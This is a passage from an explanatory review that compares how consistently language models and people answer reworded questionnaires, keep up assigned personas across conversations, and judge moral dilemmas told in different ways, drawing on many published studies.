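The questions on women's rights don't have this problem. They ask about equal pay, sexual harassment, workplace discrimination and reproductive choice, and a supporter can say "yes" to all of them. So a high score on a topic may be due to a mixed set of questions as much as to a respondent's unsettled views. The comparison between people and models is still fair, because both answered the same questions, but neither group's score on euthanasia is good evidence that it lacks a view.

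Moore and colleagues also translated questions and compared multiple-choice answers with short written arguments. Models were usually somewhat less consistent across their written arguments than across their multiple-choice answers. The researchers had no human baseline for either change, partly because they found it hard to recruit people who speak several languages and would write long answers.

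### Are base models consistent or just undecided?

The base models were generally more consistent than the chat models built from them, though the paper contradicts itself on whether this holds for Llama 3 when questions are paraphrased. This may be surprising, since post-training is supposed to give a model a steadier character.

The base models may look consistent only because they are undecided. A model that leans 67 to 33 towards supporting euthanasia on one question and 67 to 33 against it on the next would score only 0.12, which is the average for the base version of Llama 3.

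The range of the scores helps to test this explanation. If a model answered five questions on a topic with near certainty and took the opposite side on just one of them, it would score at least 0.27. The base version of Llama 3 never scored above 0.20 on any topic. So either it firmly took one side on nearly every question, or its probabilities stayed closer to the middle.

Indecision is a more likely explanation than firm answers. A model that firmly supported women's rights on every question would score near 0 on that topic, but the base model scored about 0.1. On euthanasia, firmly taking one side throughout would mean, for example, supporting legalisation while denying that it carries any risk. Researchers could check by reporting how much probability each model gives to its preferred answer, or by scoring only the preferred answers of both versions.

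### Reworded scales

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* covers 17 newer models, from the tiny Gemma 3 1B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers used a 22-item sexism scale, an 8-item racism scale and the 30-item Moral Foundations Questionnaire. GPT-5 reworded every item, and two people edited the results. The researchers recruited 150 Americans to answer both versions in one session and kept the answers of the 144 who passed the attention checks.

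They measured the share of answers that stayed the same. Averaging their published figures over the 17 models gives:

| Change | Sexism | Morality | Racism | Standard applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded items | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.62 | Range found in people |
| Reversed answer options | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.62 | Close to 1 |
| "Your answer?" instead of "Your answer:" | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 | Close to 1 |

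The researchers call the models' consistency acceptable when questions are reworded and low when answer options are reversed. The averages are almost the same in both cases, and the verdicts differ mainly because the researchers judge the two by different standards.

The standard for rewording is very lenient. A model fails only if its score is a low outlier, meaning that it falls below the lower quartile of the human scores by more than one and a half times the distance between the quartiles. If people's scores follow a bell curve, only about one person in 300 falls that low, so a model can pass while being less consistent than nearly everyone in the sample. Llama 3.3 70B passed on the sexism scale although it kept only 41% of its answers. Reporting the share of people each model is more consistent than would be more informative.

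Even so, the two smallest Gemma 3 models failed on the racism scale in all five runs, and Llama 3.1 8B failed in three. The scale has only eight items, so each changed answer lowers a model's score by 12.5 percentage points, and one or two answers can decide whether it passes.

Some of the rewordings also changed the meaning. A statement on the sexism scale changed from "many women" seeking special favours under the guise of equality to "some women" possibly doing so, which is easier to accept. On the morality questionnaire, justice went from being the most important requirement for a society to being "essential" for a good one. A careful respondent could reasonably answer the two versions differently, so a human baseline is more useful here than a target of 1.

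Some answers would also have changed even if the prompt had stayed the same, because the researchers ran each model at its default temperature. The punctuation test gives a rough idea of how many. Llama 3.3 70B kept all its answers on the sexism scale when only the punctuation changed, so the rewording must have caused nearly all the changes that followed it. But Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 64% of its answers on the racism scale after the punctuation change and 70% after the rewording. Its answers varied a lot even without rewording, and there is no sign that rewording made them vary more.

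The two studies suggest that large models are roughly as consistent as people when questions are reworded. Wang and colleagues got more mixed results with reworded personality scales, but two of their four models were small and old.

### Reversed answer options

Reversing a scale so that it runs from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" changes neither the question nor the possible answers. Yet after the reversal, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism scale, about what it would have kept by choosing at random from the six options. Gemma 3 1B kept none of its answers on the racism scale. Random choice would have kept about a quarter, since most of those items have four options, so the model's answers probably depended on where the options appeared in the list.

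Du and colleagues found a similar problem in Llama 3 8B. When they swapped the order of the two actions it had to choose between, the model kept only 45% of its choices, less than the 50% expected by chance. It tended to pick whichever option came second. When they changed only the labels, from numbers to letters or the reverse, it kept about 87% of its choices.

Larger models usually kept more of their answers, though not on every test. Qwen 2.5 14B kept 91% of its answers on the sexism scale but only 48% on the morality questionnaire. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 86% and 62%.

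It is hard to say whether people would do better, because the 17-model study didn't give its participants the reversed scales. It cites earlier research in which the order of options had little or no effect on people's answers, and concludes that a consistent respondent should score close to 1. But people fall short of that even when the questions stay the same. Park and colleagues' participants repeated 79.5% of their survey answers after two weeks, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants repeated only 51% of their ratings of moral dilemmas after about a week.

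If people saw both versions in one sitting, they would remember some of their answers and probably do better than this, though some might misread the reversed scale and tick the wrong end. Scores of 0.9 and 0.7 might both be reasonable guesses for people on a short questionnaire. Either would put the worst small models far below people. The best large models could be below people or level with them, depending on which guess is right.

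### Wording effects from human surveys

More people say that something should not be allowed than say that it should be forbidden, although the two have the same effect. In written surveys, people also favour options near the top of a list.

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested whether models show these effects. They used questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans to make 2,578 pairs, and nine models answered each version 50 times. The models were versions of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, now several generations old. The results for three of them, in percentage points, show how uneven the pattern was. A plus sign means a shift in the same direction as people's, and an asterisk marks shifts too small to distinguish from chance:

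| Change to the question | Llama 2 70B, base | Llama 2 70B, chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inviting agreement ("Wouldn't you agree...?") | +7 | +11 | +6 |
| Asking about forbidding instead of allowing | −42 | +4* | +25 |
| Reversing the answer options | +5 | 0* | −3* |
| Adding a "don't know" option | +2 | +2 | −12 |
| Removing the middle option | +12 | +26 | +25 |

None of the nine models matched the human direction on all five changes. The base version of Llama 2 70B came closest, with four.

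Its large negative result for "forbid" probably comes from a tendency to answer "yes". A model that answers "yes" both when asked whether something is acceptable and when asked whether it should be forbidden will appear strongly in favour of forbidding things. Moore and colleagues found a bias towards "yes" in later models too, although it had little effect on their consistency scores.

Models match people most closely in how their answers change when the middle option is removed, but this match is less impressive than it looks. Any answers that would have gone to the middle option must go elsewhere, and the mild options on either side are the obvious place.

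Tjuatja and colleagues also added typing errors and scrambled the letters inside words. Earlier research suggests people can read through such changes without altering their answers. Every model's answers shifted significantly in at least some of these tests. On the questions used to test agreement, scrambling moved GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers by 29 points, about five times as much as the leading wording did. Post-training made Llama 2 less sensitive to most of the survey effects but more sensitive to errors. Where errors significantly affected both the base and chat versions, the effect on the chat version was 81% larger on average.

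Survey researchers have found that people with firm opinions are less affected by how a question is worded, but seven of the nine models did not show this pattern.

Tjuatja and colleagues compared the direction of effects in models with the direction found in earlier surveys, and did not ask people the new questions. Their results therefore show that models are often swayed by different things than people are, but not whether they are swayed more. Being less sensitive to these changes also doesn't always make a model more like people, since a model that gave matching answers about forbidding and not allowing something would be more consistent than most groups of people.

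### Question order, size and reasoning

In *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements* (2025), Tosato, Helbling and colleagues tested newer and much larger models. They used a 44-item Big Five questionnaire and a 27-item test of manipulativeness, narcissism and callousness. Each model answered the questions one after another in a single conversation, and the researchers repeated this with 250 question orders. They also tried 100 paraphrases of each item. Except in the tests of reasoning, they set the temperature to 0, so random sampling couldn't explain changes in the answers.

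Larger models gave steadier answers, but even with more than 400 billion parameters, models' answers had standard deviations above 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Tosato and colleagues consider this substantial instability and suggest that current models may lack the architecture for real consistency.

They didn't retest people, but existing human data make 0.3 look less alarming. In Henry and colleagues' study, the typical correlation between people's two answers to a single personality item was 0.65. If people's answers to an item have a standard deviation of about 1 point, then one person's answers vary between occasions by:

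√(1² × (1 − 0.65)) ≈ 0.59 points

A model's answers would have to vary by about twice the 0.3-point threshold to be as unsteady as people's. The comparison is rough, because people answered again after about two weeks, whereas the models answered reordered questions. Large models may also vary less partly because they give more extreme answers, and an answer of 5 out of 5 can only move down.

Paraphrasing added to the variation caused by reordering in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, but not reliably in the 19 smaller ones. Large models aren't necessarily less consistent overall, because question order may already have changed the small models' answers so much that a new wording made little difference.

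When the conversation included previous questions and answers, the small models became much less consistent, but the four large models became more consistent, as people might when they remember what they have just said. Studies that ask every question in a fresh prompt may therefore underestimate how consistent a large model would be if it took the questionnaire as people do.

Tosato and colleagues found that reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, made answers less consistent in several families of models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, both from 2025. The answers of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models varied more with greater reasoning effort. Yet most of the GPT-OSS and Qwen 3 models gave their chosen answers a higher probability when they reasoned.

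These results are compatible because the randomness can come from the argument a model writes before it answers. The model may argue for "agree" in one run and for "disagree" in the next, then give the matching answer with near certainty each time. Something similar may explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons before answering, changed about a third of its answers on two of the three scales when only a punctuation mark changed.

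Tosato and colleagues rewrote the questionnaires to suit language models, replacing "Is depressed, blue", for example, with "Focuses on negative aspects". The answers varied about as much as before, so the instability can't be due only to questions that make no sense for a machine.

### Models and people, change by change

How models compare with people depends on the change, and the evidence is much better for some changes than for others. In this table, "above" means more consistent than people:

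| Change | People tested on both versions? | Models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Related questions on one topic | Yes, 84 people | Large models from 2024 level or above |
| Rewording | Yes, 81 and 144 people | Most large models roughly level, some small ones below |
| Reversed answer options | No | Worst small models below, best large ones possibly level |
| Final punctuation mark | No | Most models probably level or above |
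| Typing errors | No | Models from 2023 probably below |
| Question order | No | Large models possibly level or above |
| Leading questions and "forbid" | Only in earlier surveys | Different pattern, so neither above nor below |

Models fail most clearly when options are reversed or questions contain typing errors, but nobody gave those tests to people alongside the models. A human baseline for reversed options would be cheap to collect. Researchers could give one group the original scale twice and another group the original followed by the reversed version. The first group would show how many answers people change anyway, and the difference between the groups would show how many more they change because of the order.

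## Unrelated conversation and assigned personas

If a model chats about chess before answering a values questionnaire, the chat shouldn't affect how much it appears to value security. But if the user tells it to answer as Sauron, the villain of *The Lord of the Rings*, its answers should change, and a model that kept its usual answers would be failing at the task.

In 2023, Kovač and colleagues tested how well 16 models follow instructions to hold particular values, for example by telling each model that it was a person who cares extremely about power and achievement. They scaled the answers from 0 to 1, then subtracted the average score for the other values from the average for the requested ones. GPT-3.5 reached 0.68. Several weaker models scored about 0, because the instruction made almost no difference to their answers.

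### A chat about chess, then a questionnaire

To look for leaks, Kovač and colleagues had GPT-3.5 hold a conversation before it answered, without giving it a persona:

1. The researchers wrote the first message, which started a game of chess, asked a history question, proposed writing a poem, asked for a grammar correction or requested a joke.
2. GPT-3.5 exchanged five more messages with GPT-4, which had instructions to act as a human using a chatbot.
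3. The researchers added one question from Schwartz's values questionnaire as the human's next message and recorded GPT-3.5's answer. They did this separately for every question.
4. They compared the scores on the ten values after different topics, again using 50 runs with shuffled answer options.

In other experiments, they put a Wikipedia paragraph about a type of music before each question, or wrote the questions as computer code.

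The topic of conversation significantly affected all ten values. The largest shift between two topics was d = 4.33, and the largest in any of the experiments was the 5.86 for C++ code, compared with at most 0.53 in the human studies. Since d divides by different spreads for models and people, ipsative correlations are a better guide. Averaging the published correlations for each type of change gives:

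| Who answered, and what changed | Ipsative correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, text format | 0.40 |
| GPT-3.5, conversation topic | 0.65 |
| GPT-3.5, paragraph about music | 0.85 |
| People, eight years from age 20 | 0.59 |
| People, two years from age 10 | 0.66 |
| Swedish soldiers, six months in Afghanistan | 0.75 |
| People, three months from age 10 | 0.83 |

Most of the instability between conversations came from the joke. The four pairs of topics that included the joke had correlations between 0.40 and 0.52, while the other six pairs ranged from 0.70 to 0.90. After the joke, GPT-3.5 scored lower on benevolence and universalism, and higher on power and achievement, than after any other topic.

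Joking may have led GPT-3.5 to answer as a more selfish character, or may just have made its answers more random, which would pull its highest scores down and its lowest scores up. The correlations involving the joke also varied much more with the order of the answer options (standard deviations of about 0.3, compared with 0.06 to 0.20 for the other pairs), which fits the second explanation.

### Is the comparison too easy for models?

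In 2024, Kovač and colleagues tested 21 models, all released by January of that year. This time a second copy of the same model played the human, and the two copies exchanged three messages between the opening message and the question.

Without a persona, the chat version of Mixtral 8x7B kept its ordering of values most consistently, with an average correlation of 0.84 between topics. A compressed version of it scored 0.82, Qwen 72B 0.73 and Zephyr 7B 0.62. Most of the other models scored well below the human figures of 0.59 and 0.66. Llama 2 70B, for example, scored 0.47 as a chat model and 0.17 as a base model.

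Kovač and colleagues found every chat model more stable than its base version, whereas Moore and colleagues generally found base models more consistent. The scoring may explain the disagreement. An undecided model can look consistent when researchers compare probabilities, but Kovač and colleagues recorded only the most probable letter, which changes easily when a model is undecided.

Kovač and colleagues think the comparison with people is skewed in the models' favour, so they draw conclusions only from scores below the human ones. They are right to be cautious about the high scores, because children retested after only three months had a correlation of 0.83, almost the same as Mixtral's 0.84, and adults retested on the same day would probably score higher.

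It is less certain that a low score shows a model's values are less stable than people's. Kovač and colleagues shuffled the answer options, unlike in the human studies, and shuffling alone can change a small model's answers. They also assume that a conversation would change people's answers less than years of growing up did.

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that assumption. In its experiment, 200 American adults wrote advice for people facing three real dilemmas and filled in a values questionnaire after each one. Before writing about the second dilemma, some participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the rest read a fixed AI-written text. The chatbots had instructions not to recommend an action or promote any values.

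Those who chatted gave personal goals, especially achievement and power, 0.31 to 0.43 points more weight than the readers did. This difference (d = 0.37 to 0.51) is nearly as large as the biggest average change in young adults over eight years (0.53). It had almost disappeared by the third dilemma.

These are average changes, and individuals may well have changed far more over eight years than in ten minutes. The chats were about conflicts between values, so a game of chess would probably have had less effect. Still, people's answers to a values questionnaire can shift after a short conversation that isn't meant to persuade them. To find out whether models shift more, researchers would need to give people the questionnaire after the same unrelated chats they use with models.

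### Playing fifty people

When the models played personas, Kovač and colleagues measured how well the characters kept their order on each value from one topic to another (rank-order stability). Mixtral scored highest, with 0.43 when playing the 60 Tolkien characters and 0.50 when playing the 50 real people. All 21 models therefore scored below both the schoolchildren (0.57 over two years) and the young adults (0.66 over eight years).

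But the people and the models did different tasks. Each person in the human studies answered only for themselves, while each model had to answer for 50 or 60 others and keep them distinct. A closer comparison would be a Tolkien reader who fills in the questionnaire for all 60 characters after a game of chess, then does it again after correcting some grammar. The reader would know that Gandalf cares about others, but would have to guess how much Lungorthin, a demon Tolkien barely mentions, enjoys novelty. A different guess the second time wouldn't show that the reader's own values were unstable.

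The characters should be easier to keep in order than a group of schoolchildren in one respect. The researchers deliberately included villains, so the characters' values probably differ more than the children's do, and chance is less likely to change the order when the differences are large. Mixtral's score of 0.43 with these characters does suggest that it played them poorly.

It is harder to say how much of the problem comes from the change of topic. Each character had a newly generated conversation for each topic, so Gandalf's chat about chess differed from Gollum's. A second set of chats about chess might also have put the characters in a different order. Researchers could check this by giving each character two chats on the same topic, correlating the two orders, and comparing that correlation with the one between different topics.

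### Coins, lost bags and prayer

Kovač and colleagues also gave the personas decisions to make. In the donation task, a Tolkien character with ten silver coins meets a hungry beggar and decides how many to give. The researchers used 100 beggars, divided equally among elves, dwarves, orcs, humans and hobbits. In the stealing task, the character finds a lost bag of gold at an inn, with the owner's name on it. In the religion task, the persona is a real person, who draws up a schedule that sets how much time to spend on activities such as prayer and reading holy texts.

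The highest rank-order stability was 0.68 for religion, 0.31 for donation and 0.16 for stealing. The tasks probably explain some of this difference. The real people include Pope Francis, Mother Teresa and the Dalai Lama alongside Pelé and Walt Disney, so it is easy to predict who would pray most. In the stealing task, three of the six options differ only in how far the character would travel to return the bag, and Tolkien's books contain little evidence about that.

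The models that were more stable on the questionnaire also tended to be more stable in the religion and donation tasks. With the most stable models, characters who scored higher on benevolence and universalism gave more coins, and those who scored higher on power and achievement gave fewer. But these relationships were weak, and even for Mixtral the correlation between benevolence and donations was below 0.3.

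### Longer conversations

As the two copies of Mixtral talked, the rank-order stability of the Tolkien characters fell from 0.42 after 3 messages to about 0.15 after 43. Nearly all of the drop came by the 35th message.

The correlation would fall from about 0.42 to 0.15 if the typical difference between characters shrank by half, so the characters needn't have disappeared completely. Like an ICC, the correlation is roughly the share of the variance that comes from differences between characters. If the chance variance stays at 1, a variance between characters of 0.72 gives a correlation of 0.72 ÷ 1.72 ≈ 0.42, and a variance of 0.18 gives 0.18 ÷ 1.18 ≈ 0.15. Reducing the variance from 0.72 to 0.18 halves the typical difference because √0.18 is half of √0.72.

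The personas wore off as conversations grew longer. Kovač and colleagues had Mixtral fill in the questionnaire with no persona and no conversation, and used the result as a neutral profile. The longer the conversation, the closer the characters' orderings of values moved to this profile. When Mixtral had no persona, its ordering was just as stable after long conversations as after short ones.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reports that in 2024 Li and colleagues found significant persona drift even sooner, within eight rounds of conversation. They suggested that the persona instruction loses influence as it becomes a smaller part of the text the model is processing.

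Part of the effect may come from having models talk to each other. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) links persona drift to the way long conversations between models tend to settle into similar patterns. It describes the view that a model without a human partner falls back on the character its training reinforced most. A human user who kept addressing the model as Gandalf might slow the drift.

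A model's default character can also drift. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measures how close a model's internal activity is to its usual activity as an assistant. In long conversations with a simulated user, the models stayed within their normal range when discussing coding or writing, but moved well outside it when the user was working through emotional problems or discussing whether AI systems are self-aware. Chess and grammar may therefore be among the topics less likely to cause drift in a model without an assigned persona.

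### Steady answers, fading behaviour

Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, tested seven much newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. They gave the models personas with a low, moderate or high level of ADHD symptoms. Each persona talked about its workday with a neutral partner for 18 turns and filled in a symptom questionnaire, scored from 0 to 36, three times during the conversation. Three models that hadn't seen the persona instructions rated the persona's symptoms from the conversation alone.

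| Persona | Own answers, turn 6 | Own answers, turn 18 | Raters, turn 6 | Raters, turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 28.2 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| Moderate | 16.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 10.8 |
| Low | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The personas' own answers hardly changed, but the raters saw fewer symptoms in the high and moderate personas as the conversation went on. For the high persona, the raters' score fell by 5.5 points with GPT-5.1 and 1.6 with Claude.

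The steady answers are less impressive than they look, because the persona instruction described the relevant symptoms and was still available when the model answered the questionnaire. A model could therefore answer from the instruction without having behaved like the persona. Mixtral had a harder task, because the instruction "You are Gandalf" contains nothing about how much Gandalf values security.

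The decline in the raters' scores is also uncertain. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues point out that later turns may have offered fewer chances to show symptoms, and that the raters may judge longer texts differently. The raters also agreed with one another less at turn 18 (ICC 0.69) than at turn 6 (ICC 0.83). But if the decline is real, a researcher who relied on the questionnaire would miss it.

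A persona can fade more abruptly when it is removed from the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines agents in this situation, whose earlier conversation still contains the persona. The model still represents the persona but no longer speaks as that character. It might therefore describe the persona accurately while answering a questionnaire as itself.

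### Steady portrayals of the wrong person

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues also ran each persona in about 50 separate conversations per model and prompt. The assigned persona accounted for 92% of the variance in the questionnaire scores, and the choice of model for 0.3%. This is partly because the personas were so extreme. Their average scores were 1.2, 18.5 and 29.0, so even fairly erratic answers would rarely have made one persona look like another.

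The result was very different when the personas were more alike. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) had six models play five patients from published case reports. Each real patient had a known score on a standard eating disorder questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 6. The choice of model explained 49% of the variance in the simulated scores, while the choice of patient explained only 14%.

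The portrayals were very steady. For 30% of the combinations of model, patient, prompt type and question, the model gave the same answer in all 50 runs. But on average, the models always overstated the severity of the patients' illness, by between 0.7 and 1.8 points. The mildest patient had a real score of 2.64, but the models gave her average scores of between 4.1 and 5.4. During longer conversations, four of the five models tested became slightly less accurate.

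*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) describes a similar problem with values. Its personas come from the World Values Survey, which places people on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on survival and security to one on self-expression. Few personas drifted over repeated conversations. With GPT-4o, an older model, only 1.9% did, even by the stricter of two criteria. But the models struggled to portray people with moderate values, and many of these personas were closer to the survival end than the people they were based on.

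Stability between conversations therefore doesn't show that a model portrays its persona accurately. A model that answers as the same survival-minded traditionalist for every moderate persona will get very high stability scores. Researchers also need to compare its answers with those of the person it is meant to portray.

### Does context change models as it changes people?

People normally vary somewhat between contexts, so perfect stability would be a strange goal for a model. *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (2026) compares the values that people and models appeal to during a debate. On a measure of how smoothly the mix of values changes from one speech to the next, people scored 0.831 and four models scored between 0.915 and 0.952. The paper warns against treating higher scores as better. A debater who takes up an opponent's point about fairness, for example, might score lower than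 one who ignores it.

On average, GPT-5.4 (0.217) and Claude 3.6 Sonnet (0.221) changed about as much from opening to closing speech as people did (0.213), but more gradually. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.6-Plus changed only about a quarter as much.

Han and colleagues compared models with assigned personalities in four settings: small talk, a dispute over a refund, a joint decision about which artworks to save from a fire, and comforting someone who is upset. Opposite personalities were easier to tell apart in small talk and the artwork decision than in the dispute and when comforting someone. People might well become harder to tell apart in those same two settings, but the study had no human participants, so it can't show whether they do or by how much.

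In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) told models that they were in a place, such as a bar, or had been through a life event, such as a divorce. They then gave the models a personality test and compared the changes with human figures. They report that places changed the models less than they change people, and that life events often changed the models far more.

The human comparison is hard to trust because the numbers don't appear to be in the same units. Claude Sonnet 4's coefficient for divorce is 0.07, close to the human figure of 0.05, but its agreeableness fell by more than 12 points after the same prompt, a quarter of the scale. Yu and colleagues call the comparison qualitative.

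A model told that it has just divorced has a reason to change some of its answers, unlike a model whose answers shift after an unrelated joke. But published studies find that people's personalities change little on average after a divorce. A model whose agreeableness drops sharply may therefore be portraying a stereotype of a divorced person, much as the models in Haase and colleagues' study exaggerated the severity of mild patients' illness.

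Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Personas*, looked for human-like patterns inside two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. They identified the internal units whose activity changed when they told a model to have opposite personalities, such as introverted and extraverted. Which units changed depended on the topic of the question, and similar topics involved similar units. The units for a single trait could differ as much between two topics as the units for two different traits differed from each other.

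This is good evidence that the variation is systematic. Wei and colleagues also show that questions on the same topic form clusters, but their method finds the directions that best separate pre-labelled topics, so some clustering was to be expected. To call the patterns human-like in Mischel and Shoda's sense, they would need to show that personas change in different ways when the topic moves, say, from work to family.

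## Moral dilemmas told in different ways

The right answer to a moral dilemma may change when its details change. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) gives the example of a law-abiding person who wouldn't smuggle illegal medicine for a stranger but might do it for their own child. Few people would call that inconsistent, but people would call it inconsistent if the person's decision depended on whether the day was sunny or rainy.

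The weather is morally irrelevant here, but the severity of the patient's illness would clearly matter. People disagree about whether it should matter whose child is ill, since strict utilitarians count everyone's welfare equally. So a model that changes its answer has made a mistake only if the change to the dilemma was irrelevant, and a model that never does so may be ignoring something important.

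### Hostages, strangers and family

Sauter and Schirmer took 302 short dilemmas from a collection called MoralChoice and had GPT-4o write up to three variations of each. In one dilemma, a criminal gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. One variation adds that killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. Another adds the hostages' terrified screams. In the third, the hostages are "your family".

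Twenty-two models, ranging from Llama 2 7B to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were given each version 60 times, with changes to the form of the question and the order of the options. Most models were 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the moral rule when a dilemma stressed good outcomes, suffering or closeness.

Sauter and Schirmer also gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people. These 20 concerned four rules, about killing, freedom, the law and duty, so the fairest comparison uses the models' results for the same rules. Averaging the published figures gives these shifts towards breaking the rule, in percentage points:

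| What the new version stresses | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcomes | 8.3 | 9.5 |
| Suffering | 10.5 | 7.4 |
| Closeness | 12.2 | 5.8 |

People changed their answers most in response to closeness, while most models changed theirs most in response to outcomes. A few models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, responded more to suffering and closeness. It's unclear whether the models should have responded more to closeness. A utilitarian would say that people responded to it too much, and a model has no family, so it has to answer as a character who has one.

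The differences among the human figures are uncertain. A gap as large as the one between closeness and outcomes would arise by chance about 7% of the time, according to a rough calculation from the published standard errors.

Each person saw only one version of each dilemma, so the human figures are differences between groups, as with the disease problem. They don't show how many individuals would have changed their answer.

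Sauter and Schirmer also conclude that a model can agree with people on the plain dilemmas without shifting as they do when a dilemma is retold. GPT-4o mini matched people's verdicts on 65% of the plain dilemmas, while OpenHermes, a small model from 2023, matched them on only 35%. But OpenHermes's shifts correlated more strongly with people's when the new version stressed outcomes (0.52, against 0.40 for GPT-4o mini) or suffering (0.61 against 0.50).

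This is plausible, but 20 dilemmas are too few to rank the models. About 33 people answered each version, so chance alone would move the human result for a single dilemma by about 12 points, as much as the largest average shift. A correlation of 0.40 across 20 dilemmas is compatible with a true value from about −0.05 to 0.72.

### Picnics and foul smells

Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they didn't test morally irrelevant changes. Without such a test, it is hard to know how much of a model's shift comes from the content of the added words and how much from adding any words at all.

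Shaw and colleagues partly answer this, because they used dilemmas from the same collection. They put a short story before each dilemma, about something like a pleasant picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. They left out extreme events such as a death in the family, which might excuse someone from their usual duties.

In clear-cut cases, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run, Llama 3.2 3B was over 30 points less likely to follow the moral rule when an unpleasant story was added to the prompt than when no story was added. Pleasant and neutral stories also made it less likely to follow the rule. Compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones lowered rule-following by at most a little over 10 points in any model. So most of Llama's drop came from adding a story, whatever it was about.

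The other two small models were less affected, and GPT-4.1, the only large one, often showed no significant change when judging other people's actions. Shaw and colleagues didn't give the stories to people. They point out that unpleasant stories pushed models in the same direction as unpleasant surroundings pushed people in earlier experiments, but this doesn't show whether models or people were affected more.

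Extra text probably doesn't explain all of Sauter and Schirmer's results. The versions that stressed closeness were on average only one or two words longer than the originals but still moved nearly all the models towards breaking the rule.

### The same quarrel in another voice

Real quarrels contain more detail, and the person describing them usually wants a particular verdict. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was in the wrong. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each post in 11 ways:

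- Three versions made surface changes, such as altering the weather or removing a sentence.
- Two retold the story without the forum's jargon, one in the first person and one in the third.
- Six added a line that might sway the reader, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing".

Four models, all from 2024 or early 2025, then judged whether the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one was at fault, or gave no verdict.

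A model sometimes gives a different verdict when it sees exactly the same post again. Because of this retest noise, some of the verdicts that flip after a post is edited would have flipped anyway. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran each original post three times and used the majority verdict as the reference. The three runs disagreed on 3.9% to 13.4% of posts, depending on the model. Surface changes flipped 7.5% of verdicts on average, which the researchers conclude is mostly noise.

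Their floor is too high, however, because three runs have more chances to disagree than one new run has to differ from the majority. Suppose a model gives one verdict 90% of the time and another 10% of the time:

three runs not unanimous = 3 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 27%

new run differs from the majority of three ≈ 12%

When only two verdicts are in play, the second figure is always between one third and two thirds of the first. Applying this to the published figures gives a better floor:

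| Model | Three runs not unanimous | Flips expected from noise | Surface changes | First or third person | Swaying lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 1–3% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 2–4% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 4–9% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 3–7% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |

Noise could explain all of DeepSeek's flips after surface changes, but probably less than half of GPT-4.1's. Some of GPT-4.1's other flips may have been reasonable, because the removed sentence may occasionally have mattered.

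Retelling the story flipped 24.3% of verdicts on average, far more than noise would. The third-person version flipped 27.3%, and the first-person version flipped 21.3% even though it has the same narrator as the original post. Much of the effect may therefore come from removing the forum's jargon and its usual closing question, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute it to the narrative perspective. Most verdicts on the forum favour the person who posted, and recognising the forum's format may tilt a model's verdicts the same way.

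Changing the narrator may also justify a different verdict, because a sensible reader allows for bias when someone describes their own quarrel and may take a third-person account to be more neutral. Giving both versions to people would show whether they also change their verdicts, but this study had no human participants.

The lines added to sway the models didn't always work as intended. In one post, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models said no one was at fault, but three blamed him when the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of a question. Across all posts, this kind of self-defence slightly increased how often the models blamed the narrator.

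Changing the instructions without changing the story also had large effects. When the models were asked to give an explanation before their verdict, 22.8% of verdicts flipped. When they received only the story and gave advice in their own words, which a second model then classified, 55% of verdicts differed from the originals. These percentages aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because the researchers used a smaller sample with equal numbers of each main verdict. This sample had a larger share of posts in which no one was clearly to blame, and verdicts on those flip most easily.

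A change of language is another disputed case. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, gave 13 open models the same dilemmas in six languages and found that their verdicts often differed. The models didn't successfully adapt to the norms of Hindi speakers, which could have made different verdicts in Hindi reasonable. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.75 against judgments collected from people in English but only 0.32 against those collected in Hindi.

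### Doing nothing and saying no

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave people and language models moral dilemmas worded in different ways. They tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, which are now several generations old. The first of their four studies compared the models with 285 Americans, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025).

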